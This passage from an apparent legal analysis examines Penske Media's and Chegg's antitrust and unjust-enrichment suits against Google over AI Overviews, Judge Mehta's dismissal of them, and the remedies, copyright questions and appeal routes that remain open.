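After the dismissal, Singh (2026), in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, argued that Mehta had rejected only the publishers' particular theories. She would build a case on Google's monopsony power, its power as a buyer of publishers' content. Penske had alleged this power too, but mainly to explain how Google could impose an exchange. If the abuse of buying power were itself the violation, the plaintiff might not need to prove an exchange, because Section 2 doesn't require an agreement. The plaintiff would still have to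 show harm to competition, and Google's point that other companies remain free to buy the same articles would be just as much of an obstacle.

### Chegg's parallel suit

Chegg, which rents out textbooks and helps students with their homework, sued Google in February 2025, seven months before Penske did. According to MediaPost's *Chegg Sues Google, Alleges AI Overviews Destroyed Its Website Traffic*, the company said AI summaries had "crushed" its traffic and revenue, and it announced a strategic review of its business at the same time.

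Chegg depends much more on subscriptions than Penske does, so it may lose a monthly subscriber when a searcher doesn't click, although most visitors would never have subscribed. Its product is also easier to replace, because a student who wants to know how to solve a physics problem may need only a correct answer on Google's page.

Chegg would have found it harder than Penske to prove that Google caused its losses. Its chief executive told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, a year before Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. Many students took their homework questions straight to a chatbot. Penske probably faced less competition from chatbots because so much of what it publishes is news.

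Chegg's first complaint alleged reciprocal dealing, monopoly maintenance and unjust enrichment, and Penske later made all three claims along with others. Whitford reported that Google treated the cases as near copies and argued that it had no more coerced Penske than it had coerced Chegg. Mehta also treated the two reciprocal dealing claims alike. Chegg's losses may have been more severe, but it had no more of an agreement with Google than Penske did.

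## The tying and monopoly claims

Penske's four other antitrust claims were that Google:

- tied AI Overviews to its search engine;
- unlawfully maintained its search monopoly;
- used that monopoly to gain an advantage in online publishing;
- tried to monopolise online publishing as well.

Penske brought all four claims under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, so the lack of an agreement with publishers did not automatically defeat them, but Judge Mehta still dismissed them.

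Most coverage of the September ruling, such as PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026), focused on the missing agreement. Mehta's decision six months earlier in *Helena World Chronicle v. Google* involved many of the same questions and is the best guide to the weaknesses of the other claims. Penske avoided several of the Helena publishers' mistakes, but Mehta had also concluded that AI Overviews are part of Google's search engine and that publishers don't take part in the search market. A better-drafted complaint could not easily overcome either conclusion.

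### The Helena case

Helena World Chronicle runs two news websites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers runs 22 in Mississippi. They sued Google in December 2023 on behalf of a proposed class of US online news publishers, which would probably have included Penske. Both depended on Google at least as much as Penske did. Emmerich got only 0.17% of its traffic from DuckDuckGo, its second-largest source of search traffic.

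Mehta explained why he dismissed all five of the publishers' claims in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 20 March 2026. Two of the claims have no counterpart in Penske's case. One challenged Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind, and Mehta found that this challenge came years too late. The other alleged that Google had paid Apple to stay out of search. The remaining three claims concerned Google's search monopoly, tying and the market for online news.

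### Tying AI Overviews to search

A plaintiff with a tying claim normally has to show that the seller has market power, that it makes customers who want one product take a separate second one, and that this affects a substantial amount of commerce. In Penske's version, the customers are people who search on Google. They want search results but can get them only with AI Overviews included. Penske is the competitor that loses out, because someone who reads the summary may not go on to read Variety.

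Penske's theory was better than the Helena publishers' because it treated searchers as the customers, and searchers at least receive both of the supposed products. The Helena publishers had treated themselves as the customers.

The hardest part for Penske was showing that there were two products. Courts consider whether enough customers want the items separately to make selling them separately efficient. In the Louisiana hospital case, the Supreme Court treated anaesthesia and surgery as separate products because patients and surgeons sometimes asked for a particular anaesthetist, even though nobody wants surgery without an anaesthetist. A pair of shoes, by contrast, is one product because hardly anyone wants to buy just one shoe.

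Penske Media argued that people use search to find pages to visit, while Google designed AI Overviews to keep them on its own page. It pointed out that Google had offered search without AI summaries for years, that AI Mode gives generated answers without the ordinary results, and that DuckDuckGo lets people turn its AI features off. It also quoted a December 2025 decision in which Mehta wrote that search and generative AI "are not completely interchangeable".

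Google replied that AI Overviews are a "feature" of its search engine and that other search companies also combine AI-generated answers with search. On this view, Google had simply found a better way to answer some questions, as it had earlier with featured snippets.

Mehta had already agreed with Google in the Helena case. He relied partly on the publishers' own complaint, which called AI Overviews a "search feature", and Penske could avoid that problem by wording its complaint differently. But he also applied the legal test in a footnote. Google's results page can contain ordinary links, advertisements, specialised results and AI Overviews, and he found it hard to imagine people wanting one of these separately from the search engine. If AI Overviews were a separate product, he wrote, "then so is potentially every other type of search result". A competitor could then bring a tying claim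 over almost anything Google added to the page.

He also distinguished AI Overviews from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he said "may very well be a separate product". This distinction weakens Penske's use of his December remark, because chatbots and search engines can be different products even if AI Overviews are part of search.

Mehta was probably right about what users want. A patient can ask for an outside anaesthetist in the same operating theatre, but no other company offers summaries for the top of Google's results page. Some people do want search without summaries, which is presumably why DuckDuckGo lets users turn its AI off. But when Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from participants in their experiment, nearly all of those participants noticed no change or weren't sure.

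His point about every type of search result is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the claim before discovery. In October 2025, a federal court in California let Yelp, the business-review site, proceed with a claim that Google had tied its own local search service to general search, even though local results are also one type of result on Google's page. Software companies constantly add functions to their products too, and in the Microsoft case the D.C. Circuit called for evidence of the benefits and harms. Penske could reasonably have asked for the same treatment.

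### Whether Google forced people to use AI Overviews

Even if Google was offering two separate products, Penske had to show coercion. Penske said that Google doesn't offer its search engine without AI Overviews and that Google's terms of service forbid users from modifying its services. The judge in the Yelp case had inferred from the same terms that users could not remove Google's local results.

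Penske also cited a Similarweb estimate that 83% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click, compared with a Bain estimate of 60% for Google searches in general. It argued that people who stop at the summary have consumed it, whether or not they asked for it. But many of them may have stopped because the summary told them what they wanted to know. A printer company that made its customers buy its ink would cost them money and take ink sales from its rivals. Google's users, by contrast, pay nothing extra and can scroll past the summary, although fewer of them reach publishers' sites when one appears.

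Mehta let a tying claim against Google survive in 2024, in a case Fotobom Media brought over keyboard apps for Android phones. Google's bundle of "must-have" apps could plausibly have forced phone makers and carriers to install its keyboard too. Those companies were choosing between competing keyboards, but people who search on Google don't make a similar choice among summaries.

PPC Land seems too optimistic in suggesting that Mehta's remarks about Gemini were an "instruction manual" for publishers' lawyers. Mehta said that the Helena publishers' claim would fail even with Gemini as the second product (Tobitt, 2026, *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers*). A claim like Penske's would have a different problem, because people can search on Google without opening Gemini. AI Mode is more likely than AI Overviews to count as a separate product, but people choose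 to use it, so coercion would again be hard to show.

### How free articles could protect Google's search monopoly

For its monopoly maintenance claim, Penske could rely on the 2024 ruling to show that Google had a monopoly. It also had to show that Google was keeping the monopoly by harming competition, not just by offering a better search engine.

Penske's theory was roughly that a rival search engine has to pay publishers for current articles to offer good AI answers, while Google gets the articles free. Penske argued that this lets Google produce answers more cheaply, which makes it harder for rivals to win users and keeps publishers dependent on Google.

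Google's free access doesn't increase what a rival pays, but it does increase the rival's costs relative to Google's. How much this matters depends on how publishers charge. Suppose that any search engine can license all the articles it needs for a flat $100 million a year, and that people make a trillion searches, of which Google handles 89.2% and Bing 5.5%:

- Bing would pay about $1.82 per thousand searches.
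- Google would pay about $0.11 per thousand if it had to buy the same licences.
- Bing's cost disadvantage would therefore be $1.71 if Google paid and $1.82 if it didn't.

In this example, nearly all of Bing's disadvantage comes from its size. Google's free access would matter much more if publishers charged by use. If they charged $1 per thousand searches, Bing would have no disadvantage if Google paid the same price, but a disadvantage of $1 per thousand searches if Google paid nothing. Publishers might also charge Google a larger flat fee, since its summaries take more readers from them. Penske could say little about the actual terms because, as it acknowledged, AI companies generally keep them confidential.

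Google argued that antitrust law encourages companies to lower their costs, and that Google had not stopped any rival search engine from getting articles for free. Mehta had made a similar point in the Helena case, writing that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire news content "just as Google does". But the Helena publishers had not alleged any effect on Google's rivals, whereas Penske alleged that some rivals paid far more than Google for the same content. Mehta had to accept that allegation as true at this stage.

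Penske's two theories were in some tension here. Its main examples of companies paying for articles were AI companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity. But to show that AI Overviews are separate from search, Penske said that OpenAI and most other generative AI companies don't provide a general search product. OpenAI's payments are evidence of harm to competition in search only if OpenAI competes in search or might do so. Penske could answer that AI companies are potential search rivals, which Mehta's finding that generative AI threatens traditional search engines supports. Penske would still have needed to show that the cost of articles was holding those companies back.

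Google also defended AI Overviews as a product improvement. Penske replied by citing a 2010 appeals court decision that changes in product design "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". According to Jason Kint, Mehta used nearly the same words at the August hearing. Google therefore could not defeat the claim just by calling AI Overviews an improvement.

Penske also argued that search would get worse as publishers lost revenue and produced less. Google called this "sky-is-falling hyperbole". Even if Penske is right, fewer good articles would not obviously protect Google's monopoly, because Bing and other search engines depend on the same websites.

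### Why standing was an obstacle

A private plaintiff also needs antitrust standing, which requires a loss of the kind antitrust law is meant to prevent. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), an owner of bowling alleys sued a large company for buying struggling competitors and keeping them open. The Supreme Court denied damages because the owner had lost potential profits only through increased competition.

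Mehta usually asks whether the plaintiff suffered its loss in the market where the defendant restrained competition. For the monopoly maintenance claim, that market was general search. Penske is neither a search engine nor a search user, so it offered three other reasons why it should be able to sue.

#### Penske as a supplier

Penske said that it supplied the articles from which Google builds its search index, and that this supply was one side of the search market. It alleged that Google's power over searchers also gave it power over suppliers, and that Google used this power to keep the price of articles at zero.

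Mehta had rejected a simpler version of this argument from the Helena publishers. A company that supplies a market usually lacks standing to sue over a decline in competition among its customers. If a carmaker illegally drove out its rivals, a tyre maker might lose orders, but the most direct victims would be the other carmakers and car buyers. Mehta concluded that the Helena publishers had lost profits and licensing fees as publishers of online news, not as participants in general search.

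Mehta recognised an exception for suppliers whose customers form a cartel to pay them less. Penske's claim was closer to this exception than Helena's, because Penske alleged a distinct market in which Google bought publishers' content and used its dominance to underpay for it. A single dominant buyer can hold prices down as a cartel can. Elsewhere in its brief, Penske cited *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft* (2000), in which an appeals court let milk producers sue cheese makers accused of a conspiracy that lowered the price of milk.

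This was Penske's best answer to the Helena ruling, but it doesn't fit the monopoly maintenance claim very well. Search engines without monopolies also pay nothing to index websites, so Google's not paying for ordinary crawling is weak evidence of its power. Some companies do pay for AI uses, but Penske placed those uses in separate licensing markets. Being underpaid in those markets supports Penske's standing for the reciprocal dealing claim more clearly than for a claim about general search.

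#### Penske as a buyer

Penske also described itself as a buyer of search traffic, giving Google its articles in exchange. If it was Google's customer, it could more easily claim that a lack of competition had harmed it. But this argument depended on the same exchange as the reciprocal dealing claim, and Mehta had already found in the Helena case that publishers don't buy search traffic.

#### Penske as the means of harming rivals

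Penske's third argument relied on *Blue Shield v. McCready* (1982). Carol McCready's health plan in Virginia covered treatment by psychiatrists but refused to reimburse her for seeing a psychologist. She alleged that the insurer had conspired with psychiatrists to keep psychologists out of the market. The psychologists were the intended victims, but the Supreme Court let her sue because her loss was "inextricably intertwined" with theirs. The alleged conspirators took business from psychologists by refusing to reimburse their patients.

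Penske said that Google was using publishers in the same way. It argued that Google gained a cost advantage over other search engines by not paying for articles, so Penske's loss was an essential part of the harm to those search engines.

The comparison is imperfect. If an insurer refuses to reimburse a patient, the patient may stop seeing the psychologist, who then loses the fees. Bing loses nothing directly when Google doesn't pay Penske, because Bing would have to pay the same licence fee whether or not Google paid. McCready was also a customer in the market for psychotherapy, where the alleged conspiracy restricted competition, while Penske is not a customer for Google's search service in the same sense.

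Penske argued more generally that nobody was better placed to sue, and that no rival search engine could claim the money Google owed publishers. Penske is right about the money, but rivals and users would still be more natural plaintiffs for harm to competition in search. Under this approach, publishers may be unable to recover losses even when Google's search monopoly caused them.

### Google as an online publisher

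Penske's last two claims treated Google as a competitor in online publishing, because AI Overviews compete with articles for readers. In the monopoly leveraging claim, Penske said that Google had used its search monopoly to give AI Overviews an unfair advantage. For attempted monopolisation, Penske also had to show that Google intended to monopolise online publishing and had a "dangerous probability" of succeeding.

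Google argued that leveraging no longer exists as a separate claim. Penske cited several courts that still recognise it, including one in Washington, and said it was especially appropriate against a company that a judge had already found to be an illegal monopolist. But the Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that a leveraging plaintiff must show a dangerous probability of monopolising the second market. On that reading, a leveraging claim adds little to one for attempted monopolisation, and to win on either claim, Penske needed to show that Google might take over online publishing. According to *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic* (Campbell, 2026), neither Penske nor Chegg made a compelling case that Google was leveraging its search monopoly.

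#### Defining the market

Penske defined online publishing as "news articles, periodicals, reports, and other types of information" made available online. It excluded print and said online publishing takes particular skills, such as building websites and making articles easy to find in search engines.

Google said this market was too broad. Courts usually group products by what customers would accept as substitutes, and a recipe is no substitute for a report on who won at the MTV Video Music Awards. Penske replied that courts can group different products when that reflects how an industry works. A publisher of film news could start publishing recipes without much difficulty, but if publishers can easily move into new subjects, Google will also find it hard to keep competitors out.

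The Helena publishers had chosen a narrower market, online news. Mehta assumed this was a proper market but rejected their claim because they had not plausibly shown that Google dominated it.

#### Google's share of readers

The Helena publishers claimed that Google had 66% of the online news market. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out News Publishers' Monopoly Claims Against Google* traces the figure to Semrush data on visits to 215 major outlets. Google's search engine, its chatbot and YouTube together received 66% of the visits, and the publishers treated them all as news visits. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful" because the count included people watching old music videos on YouTube. The data also appeared to leave out visits through news apps. The publishers had also conceded that it was "relatively easy to enter the online news market".

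Penske avoided this mistake by not calculating a share. It called Google's share "significant", citing the high proportion of AI Overview searches that end without a click and the high proportion that are informational. Neither figure is a market share, because neither compares how much people read in AI Overviews with how much they read on publishers' sites.

The estimates of Penske's lost traffic give a better sense of scale. The highest estimate based on measured click losses is that Penske lost about 8% of all its visits to AI Overviews. If other publishers lost a similar proportion, and every lost visit counted as a reader gained by Google, Google would have about 8% of the readers who previously went to publishers. Its share could be higher, because this leaves out people who read the summaries but would never have visited a publisher. But courts usually look for a share much closer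 to half before they find a dangerous probability of monopoly.

Penske argued that Google's share would grow as publishers lost revenue and cut back. That share could become much larger if AI Mode replaced ordinary search. But Penske had to show a real danger of monopoly, and it gave no figures for how quickly Google was gaining readers.

#### Barriers to entry and Google's intent

Google also said that Penske had not identified any barriers to entry in online publishing. Penske answered that Google would create them, because new publishers would struggle to find readers if Google kept searchers on its own page, and might need expensive AI systems to compete. Penske cited the D.C. Circuit's *Microsoft* decision to argue that barriers can arise after a company becomes dominant. But in that decision the court reversed a finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise web browsers, because the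 government had neither defined the browser market properly nor shown that barriers would protect it.

To show intent, Penske relied mainly on Google's quiet refusal to offer a separate opt-out and on Marc Najork's warning about direct answers. Google said the allegations showed only that it intended to give people more useful answers. Penske's evidence suggests that Google knew publishers would lose visits and was willing to accept that. It is much weaker evidence that Google wanted to take over publishing, because Google needs publishers to keep producing articles for AI Overviews to summarise.

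## What Penske asked the court for, and what the dismissal left open

Penske asked for damages, a permanent order against Google's conduct and its legal costs, without naming a sum. It wanted compensation for licence fees that Google never paid and for visitors it lost to AI Overviews, although in a competitive market it would mostly have had to choose between fees and visitors. Judge Mehta did not rule on these requests, because he rejected the antitrust claims and left the unjust enrichment claim undecided. Penske may still be able to bring that claim in a state court, but copyright law could defeat it there.

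### The remedies

In its complaint, Penske Media asked for:

- damages for its losses, which the Clayton Act of 1914 triples in antitrust cases;
- a permanent injunction against "the unlawful and unfair conduct" it had described, which the same act allows;
- restitution for unjust enrichment, in the form of a fair price for Google's use of its articles;
- disgorgement, which would make Google hand over the profits it earned from that use;
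- costs and attorneys' fees.

The judge would have tripled only the antitrust damages. To get them, Penske would have had to prove past losses to a jury, which would have set the amount to be tripled. For an injunction, Penske needed to show only a threat of future loss. A plaintiff that wins an antitrust case also recovers its lawyers' fees from the defendant, but a winning defendant usually has to pay its own.

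Penske described its own harm only as "millions of dollars", and federal rules didn't require more at this stage. The larger figures in its filings are industry-wide. Its February 2026 brief cited a projection that AI Overviews could collectively cost online publishers up to $2 billion in advertising revenue. Its complaint cited an estimate that the market for AI content could approach $30 billion by 2034.

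MLex reported that the amended complaint of December 2025 added the tying claim, but the amendment probably didn't change the remedies much. In February Penske was still claiming underpayment and lost traffic, and defending the unjust enrichment claim. The number of plaintiffs, however, seems to have fallen. Penske's lawyers signed the February brief for Penske Media and nine of the original fourteen subsidiaries, leaving out the publishers of Artforum, ARTnews, Sourcing Journal, Sportico and VIBE. If those five had left the case, Penske could no longer recover their losses in it.

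### Unpaid licence fees and lost visits

Penske said that Google had injured it by paying nothing for articles that Google would have had to pay for in a competitive market, and by taking away, through AI Overviews, visitors who would have brought in advertising, affiliate and subscription revenue.

To calculate antitrust damages, a court compares what the plaintiff earned with what it would have earned without the violation. Early in its complaint, Penske said that without its monopoly, Google would have paid publishers separately for AI uses, and that if it hadn't, publishers would have limited or blocked its crawler. But in its formal claims, Penske listed the losses from both alternatives without explaining how they fit together.

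An example with invented round numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that:

- visitors from Google would bring Penske $10 million a year if there were no AI Overviews;
- AI Overviews reduce this to $9 million;
- in a competitive market, Google would pay Penske $2 million a year for a licence.

| | Income from Google visitors | Licence fee | Total | Penske's loss | Loss tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
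| What happened | $9m | $0 | $9m | | |
| Google pays and the summaries stay | $9m | $2m | $11m | $2m | $6m |
| Penske withholds its articles and readers return | $10m | $0 | $10m | $1m | $3m |

If Penske recovered both losses, it would get $3 million before tripling and end up with $12 million. That is more than it could have earned by either allowing Google to summarise its articles or refusing, because it would collect the fee for allowing the summaries and also the income from readers it could have kept only by refusing. Tripling makes the overpayment worse, since an extra $1 million of damages costs Google $3 million.

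A court that awarded the full licence fee in the example would have no reason to add compensation for the lost visits, because the fee already covers them. Penske would refuse any offer below $1 million a year, since it could earn more by withholding its articles.

Penske could fairly recover some licensing fees and some compensation for lost visits if it would have sold Google one use of its articles and refused another. For instance, it might have licensed Rolling Stone's archive for training but kept its current stories out of grounding. Training on old articles draws few readers away by itself, so Penske could then claim a fee for the training and compensation for the visits it lost to grounded summaries.

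The last row of the table also assumes that readers come back when Penske withholds its articles, which often depends on rival publishers withholding theirs too. Penske could answer that Google had coerced the whole industry and that many publishers would have withheld their articles in a competitive market. But an expert witness would have had to estimate how many, and most of the publishers that other AI companies have paid seem willing to sell.

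### What a licence might have cost

As evidence for a price, Penske cited publishers' deals with other AI companies. Press reports valued the biggest deal it cited, between OpenAI and Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, at "tens of millions" of dollars. OpenAI also had an agreement with the Associated Press, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had hoped to pay "a lot of money" to show New York Times articles.

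These deals show that news articles have a price, but they would have been only a rough guide to the price of Penske's. The companies generally keep the terms secret, and a total doesn't show how much is for training, how much is for grounding, or how many years it covers. Penske Media pointed out that AI companies price the two uses differently. Some have paid a flat fee for training, while Perplexity proposed sharing revenue with publishers whose articles it cites in an answer. A technical standard from September 2025 lets a website state its terms in robots.txt, including a charge each time a crawler collects a page or a model uses one to answer a question.

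If Google paid Penske for each use, the number of uses would matter as much as the price. At a hypothetical $2 per thousand AI Overviews that draw on a Penske page, 500 million overviews would cost Google $1 million, and five billion would cost $10 million. Only Google could supply the real count, and Penske could not have demanded it outside discovery.

Penske also argued that other companies have less reason to pay a fair price while Google uses the same articles for free. If so, existing deals understate what publishers would earn in a competitive market. PPC Land's *Penske Media files major antitrust lawsuit targeting Google AI content use* quotes an allegation that Google was "in talks with news publishers to license content for AI training". This helps Penske show that the articles are worth money to Google. But it complicates the claim that Google's monopoly lets it avoid paying, unless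 Google was negotiating for something its crawler couldn't collect, such as paywalled archives.

Google could also have argued that it needed no licence. Penske quoted two California judges on an emerging market for licensing books to train language models, but one of them, William Alsup, went on to say in the authors' case against Anthropic that copyright law did not entitle authors to that market. This matters less for Penske than it did for the authors, because Penske's theory rested on its ability to block Googlebot. A publisher that can refuse access can charge for it, whether or not copying the page would infringe copyright. But blocking Googlebot wouldn't remove older articles from copies of the web Google already has.

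### What an injunction would have had to require

Penske asked for the injunction in very general terms. A federal judge who grants an injunction has to specify what the defendant must do or stop doing, so Mehta could not have just ordered Google to obey antitrust law.

Penske had already argued that letting publishers refuse AI uses and stay in ordinary search wouldn't be enough as long as AI Overviews stayed at the top of the page. A court order requiring that choice would have been the obvious remedy, and it would have worked much like Google's new opt-out.

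Accepting that argument would mean ordering Google to change the layout of its results page. Mehta could have made Google put AI Overviews below the ordinary results, where Agarwal and Sen's experiment found they had no effect on clicks. This would probably have brought back many of Penske's visitors. It would also have changed the page for everyone who searches in the United States, including people who like quick answers. A judge has to consider the public interest before granting an injunction.

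Mehta could instead have ordered Google to pay, but someone would then have had to set the price. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned against making judges "central planners" who decide the prices and terms on which companies deal.

The easiest order to write, and seemingly the most realistic, would have banned Google from using Penske's articles for AI without a licence, leaving the two companies to negotiate the price. It could have covered training more fully than Google's opt-out does. But Google could still have summarised the same news from Variety's rivals, so Penske would have regained only some of its readers. For grounding, the order would have given Penske little more than the control it had already called inadequate.

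### Unjust enrichment

Unjust enrichment was Penske's only claim outside antitrust law. To prove it, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant benefited at the plaintiff's expense and that keeping the benefit would be unjust. Penske therefore didn't need to define a market or show harm to competition for this claim.

Penske first based its unjust enrichment claim on general common-law principles, but by February it was arguing under the law of California, where both companies have their headquarters. Google said that California doesn't recognise unjust enrichment as a separate claim. Penske replied that the authorities Google cited were out of date, and that it was at least entitled to restitution under a "quasi-contract", an obligation to pay that courts impose even when there is no agreement. The lack of an agreement was the main reason Penske lost the case.

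#### What Google gained

The simplest measure of Google's gain is the licence fee it avoided, which in the example would be $2 million a year without tripling. Penske also pointed to the profits from AI Overviews and to Alphabet's share price. Google said it was monetising AI Overviews at the same rate as ordinary search results. Alphabet's shares rose about 4.6% the day after Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023 and 5% after it announced the Gemini model that December.

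The share price is poor evidence of what Google gained from Penske. Investors were reacting to Google's prospects in AI as a whole, and Penske mentioned only briefly that the shares fell after Bard gave a wrong answer in a promotional video. Google's profits would also be hard to divide. Google has indexed 6.7 million of Penske's web addresses, but it says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages, so Penske's make up less than 0.01% of the total. A carefully reported article is surely worth much more than an average web page, as Penske would argue, but Penske gave no method for working out how much more.

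#### Avoiding the Copyright Act

The federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that cover the same kinds of work as copyright and protect equivalent rights. Copyright covers articles, and a state-law claim that Google copied Penske's articles without paying would very likely fail because it would protect the same right as copyright.

Penske Media tried to avoid this by limiting its unjust enrichment claim to two uses that it said copyright does not reach. The first was training that leaves no memorised copy of an article. A model sometimes memorises an article, meaning that its parameters contain a copy someone could retrieve, but training often changes the parameters without storing one. The second was summaries that are not "substantially similar" to Penske's articles. An AI Overview may closely resemble its source, or it may report the same facts in quite different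 words.

This argument is ingenious but has two problems. Courts often hold that the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims even over material it doesn't protect. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the NBA sued over a pager that sent out live scores. A federal appeals court held that copyright didn't protect the scores but that the act still displaced most of the league's state-law claim. The court left a narrow exception for copying time-sensitive news. That exception might cover Deadline's scoops, but Penske didn't plead it.

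The other problem is that the limit excludes Penske's most sympathetic examples. If Google's summary of the WWD article was substantially similar to the original, Penske could not recover for it under this claim.

Penske's better argument was that Google had used coercion, obtaining the articles by abusing its search monopoly. State-law claims can survive if they require something important that copyright infringement does not. Penske used the alleged coercion to distinguish *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case in which authors lost an unjust enrichment claim because they hadn't alleged "fraud, mistake, coercion, or request". But this argument depends on how Google treated publishers, and Mehta had just ruled against Penske on that issue.

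In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York also ruled against another publisher, Ziff Davis, holding that the Copyright Act displaced its unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI over training, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). That decision doesn't bind a California court, and OpenAI has no search monopoly it could use to coerce anyone. Still, Penske's unjust enrichment claim would probably have been in trouble even if Mehta had considered it.

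#### Why Mehta left it undecided

Mehta ended the case without examining the state-law claims, according to the Japanese trade report *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). Federal judges usually do this when they dismiss every federal claim early in a case. Penske Media and Alphabet are both Delaware corporations with headquarters in California, so a federal court can't normally hear a dispute between them that involves only state law. Mehta could hear the unjust enrichment claim only because it accompanied the antitrust claims.

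Penske can therefore take that claim to a state court. Federal law pauses the filing deadline for such a claim while the federal case is pending and for 30 days after the dismissal, so the year Penske spent before Mehta shouldn't count toward the deadline. In California, Google could try to move the case back to federal court by arguing that the claim is really about copyright.

### How final the dismissal was

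Google asked for a dismissal with prejudice, which would rule out a new suit on the same claims, while Penske wanted permission to amend its complaint. Penske said it had never had a chance to improve the tying claim in response to Google's criticisms, and that new research on clicks and new licensing deals kept appearing. A dismissal without prejudice would let Penske file a new suit. It is unclear from coverage of the ruling whether Mehta dismissed the antitrust claims with or without prejudice.

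Penske and Chegg could presumably appeal straight away, because Mehta reportedly ended both suits. A losing plaintiff can normally appeal only from a final order. In the federal courts in Washington, D.C., dismissing a whole case is final even if it is without prejudice, but dismissing only the complaint often isn't, because the plaintiff may be able to amend it.

The filing deadline would not be a serious obstacle to a new antitrust suit. Plaintiffs have four years to sue, so Penske would have until May 2028 to claim even its first losses from the US launch of AI Overviews.

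Penske would have difficulty writing a new complaint that fixes the defects Mehta found. According to 久遠, Mehta rejected the tying claim because the publishers had not shown that AI Overviews are a separate product, and the attempted monopolisation claim because they had defined the market too vaguely. Penske could define a narrower market, such as entertainment news, but it would then have to show that Google was close to dominating that market. It can't easily fix two other defects. Mehta thinks AI Overviews are part of search, and *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (Rijo, 2026) quotes his finding that Google never promised to "sell" publishers "any specific amount of traffic". Penske would need evidence of a promise, and if it had any it would probably have used it already.

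### An appeal, and the appeal over Google's monopoly

Penske and Chegg had 30 days to appeal, until 30 October 2026. A request for Mehta to reconsider, filed within 28 days of the ruling, would have postponed that deadline. It is unclear whether either company appealed or has sued elsewhere.

An appeal looks more promising than a new complaint before the same judge, because the D.C. Circuit would decide the legal questions without deferring to Mehta. Penske could argue that a monopolist can violate Section 2 without an agreement, that publishers' giving in to Google's terms counts as an agreement, and that whether AI Overviews are a separate product depends on evidence. The last point may be the easiest to win, because the California judge in Yelp's case let a similar claim continue. But winning it would revive only the tying claim, and Penske would still have to show that Google coerced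 its users.

The same appeals court is also considering Mehta's 2024 finding that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google wants the court to throw out that ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department has its own appeal. If the court hears argument on 9 December 2026, the earliest date in the joint request that Law360 reported, a decision would normally come some months later.

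If Google wins on appeal, Penske could lose the finding that it built most of its case on, and might have to prove Google's market power from the beginning. That would depend on the court's reasoning, because the court could find Google's payments to Apple and others lawful and still agree that Google has monopoly power. If the government wins, Penske keeps the finding but still has no agreement with Google, so its main problem remains. That win would help publishers more if the appeals court told Mehta to reconsider the remedies and the government again asked him to give publishers controls over their content.

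### Reactions and other routes

Rijo quotes Mehta acknowledging "the knock-on consequences to journalists, educators, and other online creators" whose work Google reuses without paying. Montti (2026) focused on this acknowledgment in his *Search Engine Journal* report, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims*, and described a gap between concern about monopoly power and what federal law covers.

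Jason Kint, who speaks for online publishers, responded that Google was "using its dominance to fundamentally undermine the open web". Rao called the ruling the second major setback of the year for publishers, after the Helena decision. Mehta held that these publishers had not stated a valid claim. Bryant's summary, that antitrust law doesn't apply to AI Overviews of news stories, is too broad, because a plaintiff with a different relationship to Google, such as a rival search engine, might do better.

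Congress could close the gap by requiring a dominant search engine to get separate consent for AI uses, as Britain's regulator has done. Publishers have asked Congress to make AI bots identify themselves, Rijo reports. That would help against crawlers that disguise themselves, but not against Google, because publishers already know when Googlebot visits.

Copyright is the most obvious remaining route in court. Penske would not have to prove an agreement or define a market, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work wilfully infringed. The June 2025 rulings for Anthropic and Meta that CJR described concerned training on books, so they offer little guidance on a summary that competes with a news story on the day it appears. But copyright protects the way an article is written, not the facts in it. It would give the most protection to a piece like "Ozzy and Me" and the least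 to a list of award winners, where a summary is most likely to replace the visit.

Copyright plaintiffs have only three years to sue, so claims from the launch of AI Overviews would begin to expire in May 2027. If Mehta dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, Google could also argue that Penske should have brought its copyright claims in the same suit, since a plaintiff usually can't sue twice over the same events under different laws.

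Some publishers are trying to make licensing easier. Two days after the ruling, a coalition that includes the Guardian, the Financial Times, the BBC and the Associated Press released a technical standard for reporting how AI companies use articles, and invited Google, OpenAI and three others to join an advisory board on licensing. The reports would provide the usage counts that publishers need to charge per use. Google has little reason to provide these counts while it can use most publishers' articles for free, unless enough publishers opt out to make its answers noticeably worse.
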